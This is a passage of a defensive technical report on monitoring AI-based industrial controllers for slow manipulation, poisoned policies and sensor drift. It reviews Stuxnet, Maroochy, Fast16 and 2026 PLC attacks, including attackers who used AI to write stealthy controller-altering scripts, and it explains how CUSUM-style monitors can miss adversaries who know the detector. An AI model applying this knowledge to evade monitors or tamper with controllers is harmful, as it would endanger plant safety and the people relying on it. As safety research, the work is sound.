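Sakura summed up the safety principle as "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The controller can act only within rule-based limits, and operators can stop it and return to ordinary control. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions hold, stay active. The plant also has emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment that is separate from the control system.

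Most of these guards act only near a limit. Before that, the earliest evidence of a poisoned policy or an altered weight would probably appear in the level and the product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say the controller holds the level within 5 per cent of its target and that they would like 2 per cent. A tighter band would also make a small persistent offset easier to detect. If the level gauge itself drifted, product purity might reveal the problem, since the level affects quality and a purity analysis doesn't depend on the gauge.

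Bad data can also reach a controller through updates. In April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, the plant started using a new version of its controller that was based partly on the plant's operating data. When Yokogawa interviewed staff, they were building another version and said they could switch straight back to the current one if the new one failed. Keeping the old version makes recovery quick and lets staff test the two side by side before the new one controls any valves.

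### Gas, data centres and heat

Yokogawa (2025) reported that several cooperating controllers of the same type now run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant. The process washes unwanted gases out of natural gas with a liquid called amine, which steam then cleans for reuse. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. It reported that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam, used about 5 per cent less electricity and needed fewer manual interventions. These were initial results, and the evaluation was still under way. The only protection the announcement mentions is the existing plant's safety functions.

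Such controllers may soon become more common. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announced that AI functions would become a standard part of the company's main plant control system, on sale from 19 November 2026. Plants that buy the system may not use these functions, but they will no longer need a special project to obtain the software.

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known case and one of the oldest. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chooses the action predicted to use the least energy within its limits. The data centre's own control system then checks that action against a second set of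 limits. The AI system discards actions in which it has low confidence, and if it breaks a safety limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can take over at any time.

The description resembles predictive control with a learned model more than trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source establishes that it is. For monitoring, the label matters less than the controller's continual change. Over nine months, the energy saving grew from 12 to around 30 per cent while the training data grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples. A fault that reduced the saving by three percentage points during that period would have looked like slightly slower progress. A test for falling performance that compared the controller with the pre-launch record would not have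 detected it.

The survey includes two live trials in commercial buildings, run with the building-management company Trane Technologies. The learned policy received about fifty measurements and adjusted the targets of a trusted controller, which operated the equipment. A bad target can still waste energy or make a building uncomfortable. Both trials took place in the mild months between summer and winter, so neither covered a full cycle of seasons.

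Lademann and colleagues, writing from outside the industry, describe a learned policy that ran the heating network of a research factory, with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. The policy replaced the supervisory rules in the PLC, but the PLC still controlled the pumps and valves locally. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, the old rules took over. The policy ran stably but performed markedly worse than in simulation.

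Part of that gap probably came from the simulator. Even after calibration against real data, its two-day totals for electricity and gas differed from the measured ones by 6 and 5 per cent. Several calibrated values had also reached the limits of their permitted range, a sign of errors in the model or the measurements. A monitor using this simulator to predict energy use would start with residuals of that size. It could subtract a constant error, but an error that varied with the weather or the production schedule would hide a slow loss of a few per cent.

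The learned policy resumes automatically once the temperature is back in range, so here too somebody would have to count the handovers to notice a worsening fault. The handover depends on one thermometer, but the tank has two others, at the top and bottom, and comparing all three would be an easy way to notice if one drifts.

### A controller that learns every night

Most controllers at real sites stay fixed until engineers replace them, so a hash can confirm that nobody has altered the approved version. By contrast, *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system in which a forecasting network updates itself every five minutes and a valve controller retrains each night at 2 a.m. The controller runs on 104 units in shadow mode, which means that it logs its recommendations and the building ignores them. Ali and colleagues say they have not yet established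 any effect on comfort or energy use.

A fixed rule keeps each valve command within 10 percentage points of the previous one, and the controller cannot relax this limit through learning. This prevents sudden movements, but a closed valve can still open completely in ten five-minute steps, so the rule gives little protection against slow manipulation.

Five checks also limit how a sensor reading can affect the forecasting network. They include rejecting readings outside the physical range and capping the size of each update. A single bad reading, however wrong, can therefore move each parameter by only one small step, and Ali and colleagues argue that the next genuine reading pushes the parameter back.

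When a sensor is ageing, no genuine reading follows the wrong one. The error is plausible enough to pass the range check, and it is in the same direction in all 288 of the day's updates. The bound on a single update is still correct, but it is little help in predicting the effect of a month of updates. Ali and colleagues present the bound as a property of the design, not as a measurement taken on site.

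Nightly retraining of the valve controller raises the same question on a longer timescale. The training rule penalises a new policy for departing from the one in use. This keeps each night's change small, but the changes can add up because each policy that replaces the old one becomes the new reference. The system also scores each candidate on Sundays kept out of training, and one score is the distance between the candidate's commands and those of the building's conventional controller. Engineers normally tune that controller once and leave it alone, so this distance should grow if the policy drifts over many weeks. The comparison could miss a false thermometer reading, because both controllers may rely on the same thermometer.

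The hotel system's best protection against slow change may be a separate statistical model built to calculate savings. The model predicts how much cooling energy the building would have used under conventional control. Engineers fit it only to days when the conventional system was in charge, and it takes no input from the two learning components. In one hotel, its predicted total for 46 days outside the fitting data was within 0.07 per cent of the metered total.

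Daily predictions are less accurate than predicted totals, because errors in both directions cancel in a total. The acceptance rules allow a typical daily error of up to 15 per cent. Suppose a model barely passed, its daily errors were independent, and a fault raised energy use by 4 per cent. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, the CUSUM formulas for a continuous stream give an average detection delay of about 11 weeks. That may be acceptable for a fault that raises a hotel's electricity bill, but it would be far too slow for one that could hurt somebody.

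### Drifting instruments in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant usually measures each important pressure, flow and level with several instruments. Technicians traditionally recalibrate the instruments during refuelling shutdowns, typically 18 to 24 months apart, and find that most did not need recalibrating. This gave the industry a reason to monitor instruments continuously and recalibrate only the ones that drift.

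Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, combined two tools for the purpose. A model learned from normal operation estimates what each sensor should read, given the readings of related sensors. A sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, then examines the residual. It adds up the same scores as CUSUM but has two thresholds:

declare a fault at log[(1 − β)/α], declare the sensor healthy at log[β/(1 − α)].

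Here α is the probability of a false alarm in one test and β is the probability of missing a fault. After a healthy result, the total resets to zero and a new test begins. CUSUM behaves like this test repeated indefinitely with the lower threshold at zero.

These probabilities apply to each test. Suppose α is 0.1 per cent, β is 10 per cent, and the test looks for a shift of one standard deviation in independent readings taken once a minute. By Wald's approximations, a fault of that size takes about 12 readings to detect. A test on a healthy sensor ends after about five readings, so a false-alarm probability of 0.1 per cent per test produces a false alarm roughly every three days.

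In practice, plants use the method to find ordinary faults, such as a pressure transmitter that slowly loses its calibration or a flow meter that reads high because of deposits. These faults develop over months, so an alarm that takes days or weeks can still come well before the next shutdown. In 2000, the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted online monitoring in principle, subject to conditions, as a basis for calibrating instruments less often.

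Under the industry's scheme, technicians still calibrate at least one instrument from each redundant group at every refuelling, because instruments that drift together can all be wrong and still agree with one another, so a statistical comparison can miss the error. For example, if the village tank had three level gauges and one drifted by 3 centimetres, it would differ from the average of the three by 2 centimetres. If all three drifted by 3 centimetres in the same direction, none would differ from the average.

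Sensors of the same make can age together, but seldom identically. An adversary with access to the shared computer that stores their readings could alter all of them at once. Ageing is also unrelated to the alarm threshold, whereas the adversary in Ramtin and colleagues' theorems chooses a change to suit it. Success with worn transmitters is therefore good evidence that sequential tests work on real drift when redundant sensors fail separately, but it doesn't show whether the tests would detect an adversary who knows the detector or a poisoned controller whose sensors are all accurate.

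The technician's visit with a separate, trusted instrument does carry over, provided the technician measures at the sensor instead of relying on the stored data.

### The people who answer the alarms

During the 35-day trial in Yokkaichi, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff told Yokogawa that they now feel comfortable with the controller, and one rated its reliability at 100 per cent. Google's operators were also surprised when their system learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual.

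The controllers' success makes human oversight harder. A veteran can spot a strange command only while there is some agreement on what a normal one looks like. Once staff have learned that strange commands usually turn out well, they are less likely to phone someone about a harmful one. After four years, fewer people may also be in practice at running the column by hand. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in several countries, warns of this loss of manual skill and recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

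The agencies also advise operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real faults. Suppose a detector gives one result a day, raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal days, and catches nine in ten real faults. If a real fault occurs once in three years, only about one alarm in 13 will be genuine.

Industry surveys often ask about plans for AI rather than whether anyone monitors the process data. Yokogawa, which sells AI systems for process optimisation, surveyed 534 decision makers at 390 manufacturing companies in 2021, and 42 per cent expected such systems to have a significant effect on plant autonomy within three years. The survey measured expectations, so it doesn't show how many plants could detect a slow manipulation. Fung, Zeng and Bauer's finding that few plants use AI-based detectors is more relevant, and it suggests that most of the methods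 tested on benchmarks have not yet been used in an ordinary control room.

### Advice and obligation

The guidance of 3 December 2025 is the most direct official statement on the subject. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it for owners of critical infrastructure. They call the computers and devices that run physical equipment "operational technology".

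To detect drift, they recommend that operators log each AI component's inputs and outputs, define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, and watch for departures. If performance or safety falls below a threshold, the plant should return to a system without AI. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest adding safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to give a person a point at which to intervene.

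The Yokkaichi controller matches much of this advice, including staged testing and a return to ordinary control. However, operators monitor the controller and no longer approve each valve movement, which departs from the strictest reading of the advice on human oversight. Approving every movement might not help much against slow changes anyway, because each command from a slightly altered policy could look reasonable, and only a comparison over weeks would reveal the pattern.

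The agencies' guidance advises operators to keep updating their models with new plant data to improve accuracy, and also to guard against poisoned data. These recommendations conflict, because the benchmark experiments on retraining show how updating a model can undo its protection against poisoning. The agencies also advise validating models in simulation before deployment, but a bad update could pass this test if the simulator was fitted to the same false data. They give no rule for how long to hold back new data or which old reference to keep.

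The agencies are firmer about safety functions. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, and that people remain responsible for functional safety. They advise operators to add the ways an AI system can fail to their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass it. They also suggest that software safety thresholds could shift from setpoints towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience. Anomaly detection would be a sensible extra layer but a poor replacement for the fixed limits of an independent safety system, because a learned detector can drift along with the plant as its baseline is retrained, which cannot happen to a fixed pressure switch.

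The document states that all actions taken under it are voluntary. The contributors it thanks include Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security monitoring and so have a commercial interest in advice to monitor more. The agencies also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly address office and business computing.

Binding rules come mainly from older law that does not mention learned controllers. In the United States, OSHA's process safety standard requires plants with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to inspect and test their controls, including sensors, alarms and interlocks. Plants must also assess process changes before making them, which would normally include giving a learned policy control of a valve. Nuclear operators' licences require them to check and calibrate safety instruments.

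In 2025, the US federal energy regulator approved a standard that requires operators of the more important power grid systems to monitor traffic inside their control networks, with compliance phased in from 2028. This monitoring can reveal an intruder or an unexpected command. The standard does not require anyone to check whether the voltages reported in that traffic are accurate, or whether a controller that receives accurate voltages is slowly getting worse.

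## What documented control-system incidents show

Attackers have damaged plants through their control systems since at least 2000. In the best-known case, the Stuxnet malware strained uranium centrifuges in a way that could be mistaken for poor engineering. Later incidents were mostly abrupt, and some attackers left a message on the operator's screen. No published account reports that a change-point method or a learned detector discovered the tampering. People found it, sometimes while investigating something else.

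### Two attacks at Natanz

Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin at supersonic speed to separate isotopes in a gas. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes two attacks on them. The first raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and the second, years later, changed the speed of their rotors. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, calls the pressure attack about ten times as complex and stealthy as the speed attack.

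In the pressure attack, Stuxnet took over the controllers that protected groups of connected centrifuges. Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* describes how it worked the valves to build up pressure, which damaged both the machines and the enrichment process. Operators saw nothing wrong on their screens because the hijacked controllers sent them a recording of normal readings. The attackers seem to have deliberately avoided sudden destruction, because hundreds of centrifuges failing at once would have led Iranian engineers to examine the wreckage and probably find the cause. Extra strain would instead make the rotors break early, often after the pressure had returned to normal.

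Stuxnet's attack on centrifuge speeds came in brief episodes, weeks apart. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010) points out that many centrifuges crashed over a fairly short period, which Stuxnet could explain. Mechanical failures and operating problems were the usual explanations for trouble with this type of centrifuge. The institute found the overall effect of the attack hard to assess. If the attackers wanted to destroy every centrifuge, they failed, but if they wanted to break a limited number without being noticed, they may have succeeded for a while.

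By Zetter's account, the sabotage had been going on for about a year before the events that led to its discovery. In June 2010, a small antivirus company in Belarus found the malware while examining ordinary office computers in Iran that kept restarting. The plant's process data played no part in the discovery. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) argues that without the later speed attack, nobody would have discovered the pressure attack. Nobody can test that claim, but analysts did come to understand the stealthier pressure attack only after the cruder speed attack had attracted their attention.

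### What a monitor at Natanz could have used

Neither attack resembled the village's ageing gauge. The changes in rotor speed were large and temporary, so even a check that used only the current reading would have caught them if the speed data had not been falsified.

A watermark might have exposed the recording, but only if a separate device had added and checked it, because a hijacked controller has access to any signal it generates. It would have been simpler to connect a vibration sensor or pressure gauge to its own recorder, or to have a technician count the broken centrifuges by inspecting the discarded machines.

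A change-point method could have worked on that count. Suppose a plant scraps an average of 16 machines a week, with a standard deviation of 4, and hidden strain raises the average to 20. If the operator accepts one false alarm in five years, the CUSUM formulas for a continuous stream give an average detection delay of about eight weeks, during which the plant would lose about 30 extra machines. This is slow, but much faster than a year. The method works whether the strain is continuous or episodic, provided the breakages are spread out.

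The alarm would not identify the cause. If the machine were an unreliable type, engineers would probably suspect the bearings first, then the operators. They would need the separate pressure or speed record to investigate further.

### Sewage releases at Maroochy

Between February and April 2000, the new sewage control system in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, kept failing because a former employee of the contractor that had installed it was sending it false commands. Pumps did not run when they should have, and alarms did not reach the central computer. By the usual estimate, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

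Because the system was new, ordinary start-up problems were the obvious explanation. An engineer for the contractor recorded the messages between the pumping stations and the central computer, ruled out equipment faults, and concluded that a person was interfering. Police arrested the man on 23 April.

The Maroochy attack was slow only in that the interference went on for weeks. Each stopped pump was a sudden change, and the water balance that Urbina and colleagues used for a tank could have revealed it within minutes, provided the level reading was genuine. Counting pump failures per week would have worked less well than counting scrapped centrifuges, because the system had been operating for only a few weeks and the engineers had no reliable record of how often it failed when healthy.

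### Altered calculations in 2005

A much older case of sabotage, from 2005, became public in April 2026. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that the security company SentinelOne identified the malware used in the attack, Fast16, which altered the results of high-precision calculation software. SentinelOne found evidence that the United States may have developed it. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press account of the possible consequences, which range from faulty research to catastrophic equipment damage. This account of what the malware could do is weaker evidence than a record of damage it caused.

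About 21 years passed before anyone publicly identified the attack. A detector at the plant would have had little chance of finding the cause, because the sensors and controllers would have worked correctly on equipment designed with wrong numbers.

A learned controller trained on a simulator depends on the simulator's calculations, so an error there could enter the policy before anyone installs it, much as poisoned training data would. An engineer can guard against this by repeating some of the calculations with different software on an isolated computer. The computer needs to be isolated because fast16 spread across networks, and a second computer in the same office might have given the same wrong answer. The engineer can also check the calculations against measurements from the finished plant, but by then the operator has already paid for the equipment.

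### The 2026 campaign against US controllers

An earlier campaign was easier to notice than the one in 2026. Starting in November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacked controllers in water utilities and other facilities. The attackers left a political message on the screens, according to the FBI, so operators knew at once that something was wrong.

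The attackers also replaced the controllers' logic. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies, reports at least 75 compromised devices. The agencies were still observing the malicious code more than two years later, so even a conspicuous message on the screens had not ensured that someone checked every controller's program.

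The agencies published the advisory on 7 April and updated it on 22 July. Iranian-affiliated attackers had been disrupting PLCs in the local government, water and energy sectors since at least March, causing some victims to lose money or interrupt operations. The attackers falsified the data on operators' displays and altered or deleted parts of the controllers' logic. Some of these changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without anyone being alerted.

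In one case from the July update, attackers at a US site installed a program that kept the logic needed for ordinary operation but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The case is particularly relevant to slow manipulation because a plant altered this way could run normally for months. The harm would begin only when something else pushed the process towards a limit.

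In a different kind of attack, which started at the end of July, attackers locked operators out of their controllers, and the utilities could no longer monitor or control some of their equipment. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice of 30 July, cites reports from at least seven states in the first few days. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell people to boil their water.

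Several utilities switched to manual operation after a cyberattack on water systems in multiple states (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). The targets included more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). They also included utilities with mature cybersecurity programmes, according to WaterISAC, the water industry's security information centre (2026, *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT*).

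In late August, CISA said that more than 100 exposed water-sector systems had been targeted in July and that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports targeting in at least 12 states. Its headline may overstate the number of utilities, since one utility can have several systems. In the same week, Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) reported that attackers had affected water pressure in some towns and that officials had issued precautionary boil-water notices. The two accounts are compatible if a short local notice does not count as significant disruption, but a national summary can then leave out effects that residents would notice.

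Sabin also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iranian-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant at about the same time. The type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown, so the case provides little evidence about detection.

The group behind the tampering spent 18 months preparing, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Palo Alto Networks. A monitor of the water level or pressure would have had nothing to detect in that period, because the process had not changed.

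### How the changes came to light

The table compares the cases. Its last column is a judgement about which data could have exposed each change sooner, and the sites may not have had the equipment to collect that data.

| Incident | What changed | Time to discovery | How it came to light | Data that could have shown it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, pressure attack | Gas pressure, hidden by recorded readings | Years | Analysts studied it after finding the later attack | Separate pressure gauges, counts of broken machines |
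| Natanz, speed attack | Rotor speed, in brief episodes | About a year or more | An antivirus company examined restarting computers | Separate speed or vibration sensors, counts of broken machines |
| Maroochy | Pumps and alarms | Weeks | An engineer recorded the system's messages | Genuine sewage levels compared with pump activity |
| Fast16 | Results of engineering calculations | About 21 years | Security researchers analysed the malware | The same calculation on a separate computer |
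| US controllers, 2023 | Logic and screens | Immediate for the message, longer for some of the code | Operators saw the message | Comparison with trusted logic |
| US controllers, spring 2026 | Displays, safe limits, shutdowns and alarms | No figure published | Agencies worked with the victims | Comparison with trusted logic, separate gauges |
| US water systems, late July 2026 | Operators' access to controllers | Days at most for the first reports | Operators lost monitoring or control | The loss of control was itself the evidence |

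None of these incidents is a documented case of a sensor reading that moved a little further from the true value each day. The pressure attack at Natanz comes closest to slow manipulation because its damage accumulated, but it used recorded readings to hide large changes. The best practical support for the CUSUM ramp calculations therefore comes from natural drift, such as that of ageing transmitters in nuclear plants.

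The pattern in the table is partly due to abrupt attacks being easier to discover than slow ones. An attack that locks out an operator will appear in the record within days, whereas one that slightly increases equipment wear may never appear. Even if both kinds were equally common, most known cases would be abrupt.

### Why a trusted copy matters more than a statistic

Suppose the village's PLC has a rule that closes the inlet valve when the water reaches 2.8 metres, and somebody deletes it. The level still varies around 2 metres and every residual looks normal. In the estimate log(γ)/D, D, the evidence per reading, is zero, so a change-point method cannot detect the deletion however long it runs. The deletion first shows in the data when another fault drives the water past 2.8 metres. With a surplus of 10 litres a second, the tank then overflows in a little over three minutes.

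Comparing the running program with a trusted copy would reveal the deletion at the next check. With daily checks, detection would take 12 hours on average and 24 at most, however small the change. The updated April advisory and the July notice both tell operators to make this comparison.

The FBI and EPA describe a victim organisation that noticed discrepancies between the programs at several of its sites and then reported modified files. It appears to have found the altered logic because its other sites served as makeshift trusted copies. A utility with a dozen similar pumping stations could make this check with little effort, but it fails if the attacker changes every station's program in the same way, and legitimate differences between sites would raise false alarms.

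The agencies warn that a backup used as the trusted copy may itself contain malicious logic, and they advise operators to keep copies offline. WaterISAC adds that the contractor who set up the controllers should not be the only one with a copy. Otherwise a small utility might have nothing to compare with until it reaches the contractor.

Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to the program. The agencies recommend using it, but only after checking the program, because the switch would otherwise lock in any changes an attacker had already made. A learned controller needs the same check before an engineer records its hash.

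A compromised controller may also report a false version of its own program. Stuxnet hid its changes from engineers who inspected the controllers with their usual software. A careful comparison therefore needs a clean computer and, ideally, a way to read the controller's memory without relying on the suspect program. Most small water utilities could not do this every day, but they could do it after an incident or during annual maintenance.

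Legitimate changes are the main source of false alarms. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory by five US agencies, suggests looking for configuration changes without a matching work order. This would help distinguish an attack from maintenance even when they look alike in network traffic, as IntelFusions reports they may in the 2026 campaign. The check depends on engineers filling in work orders, even for small overnight repairs.

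### Readings that bypass the controller

Comparing programs does not reveal a false gauge reading, so a monitor needs its own source of data, as the altered displays of 2026 show. If a compromised PLC sends the detector a false tank level, a better statistical method still analyses false data. The village's second gauge would therefore need its own recorder, with no link through the PLC. A float switch wired directly to a siren would cost less and would still work if the PLC's alarm logic were deleted.

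The same reasoning applies to the independent safety system. The August advisory lists programmable safety controllers among the targeted models, and the agencies warn that unauthorised access could allow manipulation of interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. A safety controller that an attacker can reprogram over the same network does not provide independent protection. Mechanical relief valves and hardwired switches have no program to alter, but they can stick or wear out and need regular tests.

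Change-point methods become useful again once the readings come from separate instruments. They can detect, for instance, a pump that runs longer each week to move the same amount of water. They would have added almost nothing in the abrupt lockouts of July, because the operators already knew they had lost control. After that, it mattered whether the operators could run the equipment by hand, and the FBI and EPA list that ability among the factors that determined how badly each utility was affected.

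### AI on the attackers' side

In the August advisory, the agencies describe attackers using AI to write scripts that can read and alter the memory and logic of Siemens controllers. The scripts posed as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies judge that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and they say AI greatly reduces the time and expertise needed for such work.

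The agencies say these attackers were using their access to understand the target environments, which makes the well-informed adversary assumed in the theorems more plausible. Such knowledge still falls far short of a complete model of a plant, and the July lockouts did not require one. But defenders should be wary of assuming that only an insider could know how a small waterworks normally behaves.

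The disguise also means that an extra monitoring program on the plant's network might be the operator's anomaly detector or the intruder's software, so the operator needs to keep a current list of approved tools.

### Has anyone manipulated a learned controller in the field?

As far as the published accounts show, none of the incidents in the table involved a learned controller, so they leave this question open. The PLCs in the 2026 campaign ran logic that engineers had written, and the attackers changed it directly.

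There are reasons to think manipulation of learned controllers is still rare. Few plants have such controllers, and an attacker who can already delete an alarm has little need to poison a training set. A learned controller also usually sits above ordinary PLCs, which offer a more direct way to cause damage. These reasons apply less to an attacker who wants a plant to run slightly worse for years than to one who wants quick, visible effects.

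A lack of public cases would be weak evidence of safety, because several things have to happen before a case becomes public:

expected public cases = manipulations per controller-year × controller-years × share that become public.

Suppose 100 learned controllers had each run for three years without a single public case of manipulation. If every manipulation became public, this record would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of at most one per 100 controller-years. But suppose operators notice half of all manipulations, correctly diagnose half of those, and publish a fifth of the ones they diagnose. Only 5 per cent would then become public, and the upper limit would rise to one manipulation every five controller-years. These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Operators could miss nearly all slow manipulations, in which case the record would set almost no limit on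 how often they occur.

The known incidents show how attacks can stay out of the public record at each stage, from detection to disclosure. No one publicly identified Fast16 for about two decades. At Natanz, broken centrifuges could easily be blamed on mechanical trouble, and by the end of 2010 Iran had not admitted that Stuxnet had attacked the plant. With a learned controller, routine retraining could also overwrite the only copy of the altered policy.

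None of this is evidence that hidden manipulations exist, because there would be the same lack of reports if nobody had ever tried one.

Random audits would provide better evidence than waiting for reports, because they would not depend on operators noticing tampering and being willing to publish it. An auditor could visit a random sample of plants with learned controllers, compare each running policy with an archived version and check the plant's main sensors with a separate instrument. If 60 visits found no tampering, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of all plants with learned controllers had tampering of the kinds the audit can detect. To catch poisoning older than the archived version, the auditor would also need to examine the training data or test the policy against a controller built from a different source.
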